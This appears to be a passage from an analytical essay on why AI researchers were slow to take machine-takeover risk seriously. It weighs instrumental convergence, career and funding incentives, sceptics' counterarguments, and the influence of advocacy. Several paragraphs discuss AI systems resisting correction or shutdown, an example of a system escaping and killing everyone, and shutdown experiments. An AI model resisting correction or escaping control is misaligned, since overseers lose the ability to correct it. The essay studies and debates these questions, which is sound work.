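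Fiction probably made the public more likely to believe that AI could destroy humanity, though it could also have made the idea less respectable among researchers. Of the Americans who told YouGov in 2025 that AI was likely to destroy humanity, more had probably seen *The Terminator* than had read Omohundro's work.

### Missing concepts

Another explanation is that researchers lacked the ideas they needed, possibly including an ethics of extinction. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people and a war that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors could rebuild and civilisation could continue for a very long time. Anyone who accepts this has a strong reason to study even an unlikely cause of extinction. Without this argument,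 a researcher might give a remote chance of a machine takeover no more attention than other unlikely misfortunes.

This explanation predicts that philosophers would take up the concern first, some time after 1984, and Bostrom fits that well. But people campaigned against extinction by nuclear war long before Parfit wrote. In 1955 Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto warning that such a war might end the human race, and they didn't need a theory of why that would be bad. So the lack of an ethics of extinction would hardly have stopped a researcher who thought the danger was real. It may have mattered more to people who thought the danger improbable and needed a reason to work on it anyway.

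The other candidate is a general account of goal-directed agents, from which it follows that a machine with a harmless task may resist correction. Here the evidence from Lake Como is quite strong. Powell lists the dangers that the group identified, from an unpublished outline by one of its members. They included:

- "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems";
- autonomous networks that run cities and disregard human values;
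- machines that help political megalomaniacs;
- cut-throat international competition.

The list is impressive for 1972, but nothing in it suggests that a machine might have a reason to keep people from correcting it, even though Good's paper was among the conference materials. Like Wiener, the group thought of loss of control as a failure to understand the machine, and it proposed research on programs that could understand other programs. That is a sensible way to improve understanding, but it also makes the danger look like a technical problem that engineers can solve when it arises, which probably made it easier to put off.

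If the explanation is right, then after Omohundro published the general argument, people who knew it should have been more worried than people who didn't. Field found some support for this. Of his respondents, 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, while 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. Among those more familiar with the idea, 29 per cent agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41 per cent of those less familiar with it. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

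His figures don't support much of a causal claim. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, which means that differences in familiarity account for only about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. About a tenth of the respondents were AI safety researchers, who learn the term at work and could make up nearly half of those who knew it well. People who are already worried about AI are also more likely to read about the risks.

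51 per cent of all respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, so many of them evidently had something like the idea without knowing its name. By 2025, then, lacking the concept explained at most a small part of the resistance.

### Careers and money

Yampolskiy compares the AI industry with tobacco companies that called cigarettes safe, and argues that people whose salaries, shares and reputations depend on AI will find it very hard to accept that it is dangerous. If he is right, people who have retired or work elsewhere should take up the concern before those with the most to lose.

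Several cases fit this explanation, including the meeting Michie organised in 1972. He first planned it entirely around threats and called it "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker". While he was organising it, Lighthill's review began to threaten his funding. "Responsibility" in the title became "implications", and the group's terms of reference expanded to include the benefits of the research. Powell thinks the review may have influenced this change, and the timing supports her, though she doesn't claim to have proved it.

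Yampolskiy reports a more recent example in which, after a paper on deliberately malicious AI, some senior researchers told its writers they were worried about its effect on future funding. Hinton wanted to be free to criticise Google and left before he raised the alarm. This fits the idea that working for such a company discourages people from speaking, although he was also 75, which may have been another reason to leave.

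Concern grew inside the companies that profit most from AI, which is the opposite of what a simple version of the explanation predicts. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all employed people to work on AI safety, and their heads signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

Part of the answer is that people were sometimes concerned about AI before they founded companies to build it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says the writings that alarm today's campaigners also inspired Sam Altman to found OpenAI. Someone who believes dangerous machines are coming anyway may conclude that careful people should build them first. In 1966, Cade made much the same argument about countries.

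Employees also have unusual influence. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) treats AI researchers as a network of recognised experts with access to top decision-makers in companies and governments, and looks at their power as organised workers. A company that needs scarce specialists can't easily forbid them to discuss something they care about.

A less flattering possibility is that warnings are good for business. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who accuses some chief executives of wanting regulation because it would protect their companies from new competitors. This may be true of some of them, but it doesn't explain warnings from employees such as Coxon, who resigned before giving his.

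Money therefore seems to influence what people conclude from the danger more than whether they recognise it. A company can easily accept that AI is dangerous and that a responsible company should build it, but would find it much harder to accept that nobody should.

Bostrom was well placed to notice if the field was protecting itself. In *Letter from Utopia*, an interview, he says he had feared that developers who felt vilified would unite in denying any risk, but that this had not happened. He may have been generous because he wanted good relations with developers, though he also had more reason than most people to complain about them.

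### The case that waiting was reasonable

All these explanations assume that something kept researchers from appreciating a good argument. A sceptic can reply that the argument wasn't good enough, and that researchers began to take it seriously at about the right time.

The best version of this case starts with what had been published. Until 2008 nobody is known to have published a general reason why a machine with a harmless task would resist its owners, so a researcher who read Good's paper and was not concerned had not overlooked such an argument in it. The argument available after 2008 was about idealised agents, and nobody knew whether real machines would resemble them.

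Researchers also had nothing to measure. The audience in Phoenix laughed in support when Etzioni said that Bostrom's talk was blissfully devoid of data, although he admitted that the subject made this unavoidable. Conitzer notes that scientists can make reasonable long-term predictions about asteroids or the climate, but AI has surprised its own researchers within a few years. In 2016, the end of the century was as far away as the early 1930s, before Turing laid the theoretical foundation of computer science in 1936. No one in the early 1930s could have said anything useful about the safety of neural networks.

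People who extrapolate technological trends have a poor record as well. Fisher and Severini cite the historian Henry Adams, who saw that coal output kept doubling and derived a general law of acceleration from it. In 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini argue that people disagree about the future of AI mainly because they view history and technological change differently, rather than because they know different technical facts. They conclude that anyone who considers a transformation inevitable has a heavy burden of proof.

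At the same conference, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi asked his colleagues to imagine that, after the discovery of the structure of DNA, people had talked only about how to abuse it. Conitzer thought this was an excellent point, but added that if research develops unexpectedly, some present fears will prove unfounded, and some real dangers will be ones that nobody has thought of.

On this view, Bengio behaved as a scientist should when he waited for evidence and then changed his mind within a few months.

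This is a strong defence of the researchers who did nothing before 2008. It is weaker after that, because it predicts that people who knew the argument would have rejected it for stated reasons, and surprisingly few of them wrote any down. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found hardly any academic publications that systematically set out the case against the concern. Critics mostly wrote opinion pieces and social media posts. One of the seven philosophers and researchers who wrote the paper works for the Future of Life Institute, so not all of them were neutral, but anyone can check the claim by searching for academic publications that make the case.

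They reconstruct three of the critics' arguments, which they call the Distraction Argument, the Argument from Human Frailty and the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. The Distraction Argument has two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate discussions of policy while they ask to regulate themselves, and turns the attention of companies and politicians to the future.
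2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the harm that AI is already doing.

Swoboda and colleagues question the causal claims in the first premise. Investment in generative AI increased nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, since it increased both investors' excitement and other people's fear. They also argue that investment doesn't have to distract anyone, because it could pay for work on both present and future problems. They add that academics, politicians and charities signed the statement on extinction alongside the executives.

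Their reply seems right about investment. In any case, the Distraction Argument is about what people should discuss and can't show that machines will remain under control. It also doesn't explain the early delay, because before 2014 so few people discussed the danger that they could hardly have distracted anyone.

The objection about evidence is more serious. Krueger concedes that no safe experiment can settle whether an AI system would kill everyone. But researchers could test parts of the argument, as Palisade later did in its shutdown experiments. Waiting for decisive evidence is also reasonable only if that evidence will arrive before the harm.

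The argument also doesn't need to show that most machines would escape. Krueger imagines a system with a 99 per cent chance of making its owner phenomenally rich and powerful and a 1 per cent chance of escaping and killing everyone, and thinks many people might choose to run it. If 100 people did so, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one escape would be

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63.$$

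Krueger made up the 1 per cent figure for the example, so a sceptic can fairly question it. The calculation shows only that a researcher could think any single system is very probably safe and still have reason to worry.

Krueger's account of his own early views may explain why so few people checked the argument. Before 2012 he knew of the claims that AI systems would seek power and resist being shut down, but he assumed that researchers had good reasons for not worrying. This is a sensible assumption for a student, who can't examine everything. But if most people in a field assume the same about one another, they can dismiss an argument that almost none of them has examined.

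### Whether funding and advocacy explain the uptake

Some critics think the recent uptake of AI safety concerns needs explaining more than the delay does. They suggest that the reasons for concern hardly improved, and that wealthy donors and a well-organised movement made them seem important.

The most detailed study is by Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They describe a community that grew up from the early 2000s around the study of existential risk, effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and longtermism (the view that influencing the distant future is a moral priority). They argue that its members share both values and ways of producing knowledge, and keep the community going in four ways:

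- online forums and career advice;
- forecasts of AI progress;
- research papers;
- prize competitions.

In one example, a student joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job at an AI company and then notices that the same community is shaping what companies, universities and governments think. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to the community's causes through the FTX Future Fund, which closed when his exchange went bankrupt.

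*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws a warning about monoculture from this study. A small, close-knit group that relies heavily on trust and reputation has great influence on policy, and its members may all make the same mistake. If 300 signatories of a statement learned its argument from the same forum, their agreement is weaker evidence than that of 30 people who reached it separately. *Epistemic Norms* proposes that researchers publish their methods and results so that outsiders can challenge them.

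If money and organisation were the main causes, concern should have risen and fallen with funding. November 2022 is a rough test, because FTX collapsed in the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT. A major source of funding disappeared just as AI visibly improved, and over the next six months concern grew faster than ever. Other donors remained, but this suggests that ChatGPT mattered more than FTX's Future Fund. Ahmed and colleagues themselves say the community was still strong.

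The surveys are also evidence against a simple version of the explanation, in which advocacy persuaded many researchers that disaster was more likely. If it had, the median estimate would probably have risen, but the median AI Impacts respondent was no more pessimistic in 2023 than in 2016, despite years of well-funded advocacy. Advocacy does seem to have persuaded more researchers that the subject deserved work.

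Hinton and Bengio gave technical reasons for changing their minds, but earlier advocacy also contributed. Bengio had read Russell's book, Russell credited Omohundro and Bostrom, and donors had paid for Bostrom's institute. Philanthropy therefore helped keep the argument in circulation while most AI researchers ignored it, and better machines later gave people a reason to reconsider it. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) similarly traces AI safety to old worries about a technological singularity and the recent spread of machine learning into critical infrastructure, and mentions philanthropists' interest.

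Other critics object to the movement's intellectual origins. *Whose Safety?* (2026) draws on Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who connect AI safety to a second wave of eugenics through a group of overlapping ideologies that includes transhumanism and longtermism. This history could help to explain why the Extropians took up the concern so early, since people who hope for superhuman intelligence are more likely than most to think about how it could go wrong. It is also a good reason to examine whose interests people in the movement have in mind, but it isn't evidence about whether a machine can do its task better by staying switched on.

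*Whose Safety?* also calls the community insular and points out that companies design their own safety frameworks without democratic deliberation. These criticisms could be right even if the four-premise argument is sound, because being right about a danger doesn't entitle people to decide what everyone should do about it.

If funding discredits the later concern about AI safety, it discredits the earlier lack of concern equally, because unconcerned researchers had financial interests too. Michie's colleagues had grants to protect in 1972, and Facebook employed LeCun in 2019.

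### Which explanations the evidence can separate

The record shows mostly silence before 1990 and open resistance after 2014, so the two periods need different explanations. Distrust of outsiders can explain why people dismissed Bostrom, but in 1972 there was hardly anyone outside the field to distrust. The group at Lake Como may have overlooked the most important reason for concern because they lacked a concept, but that can't explain why LeCun rejected the same reason in 2019, when he said he understood it perfectly well. The years between are harder to classify, because by 1993 the warnings were coming from outsiders while the argument was still incomplete.

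For the early period, the hardest question is whether researchers lacked the concept or lacked the interest to look for it. People who don't care about a question seldom find the idea that would answer it, so either cause would leave the same gap in the literature. At Lake Como, the group spent five days on the social implications of their work and still overlooked the idea, which suggests that the concept was missing. But the failure of Michie's later plans shows that most of them weren't very interested either. More archives like the one Powell used would help, particularly letters from people who read Good and considered replying.

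For the later period, the evidence is against distance as a complete explanation and against the view that money alone produced the concern. It can't yet separate a low opinion of the argument from a low opinion of the people making it, because researchers who dismissed Bostrom often had both. A fairly inexpensive experiment could separate them by giving researchers the same passage and telling half that a philosopher wrote it and half that a Turing Award winner did. Field's results can't do this because his texts differed in content as well as author.

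It is also hard to separate the effects of better evidence from those of better advocacy, because AI systems, arguments and budgets all grew after 2014. Separating them would require surveying the same researchers every year or two, asking what they had read and who funded them, and checking whether their views changed after a new model came out or after a new grant arrived. Surveys that draw a new sample each time won't help much.
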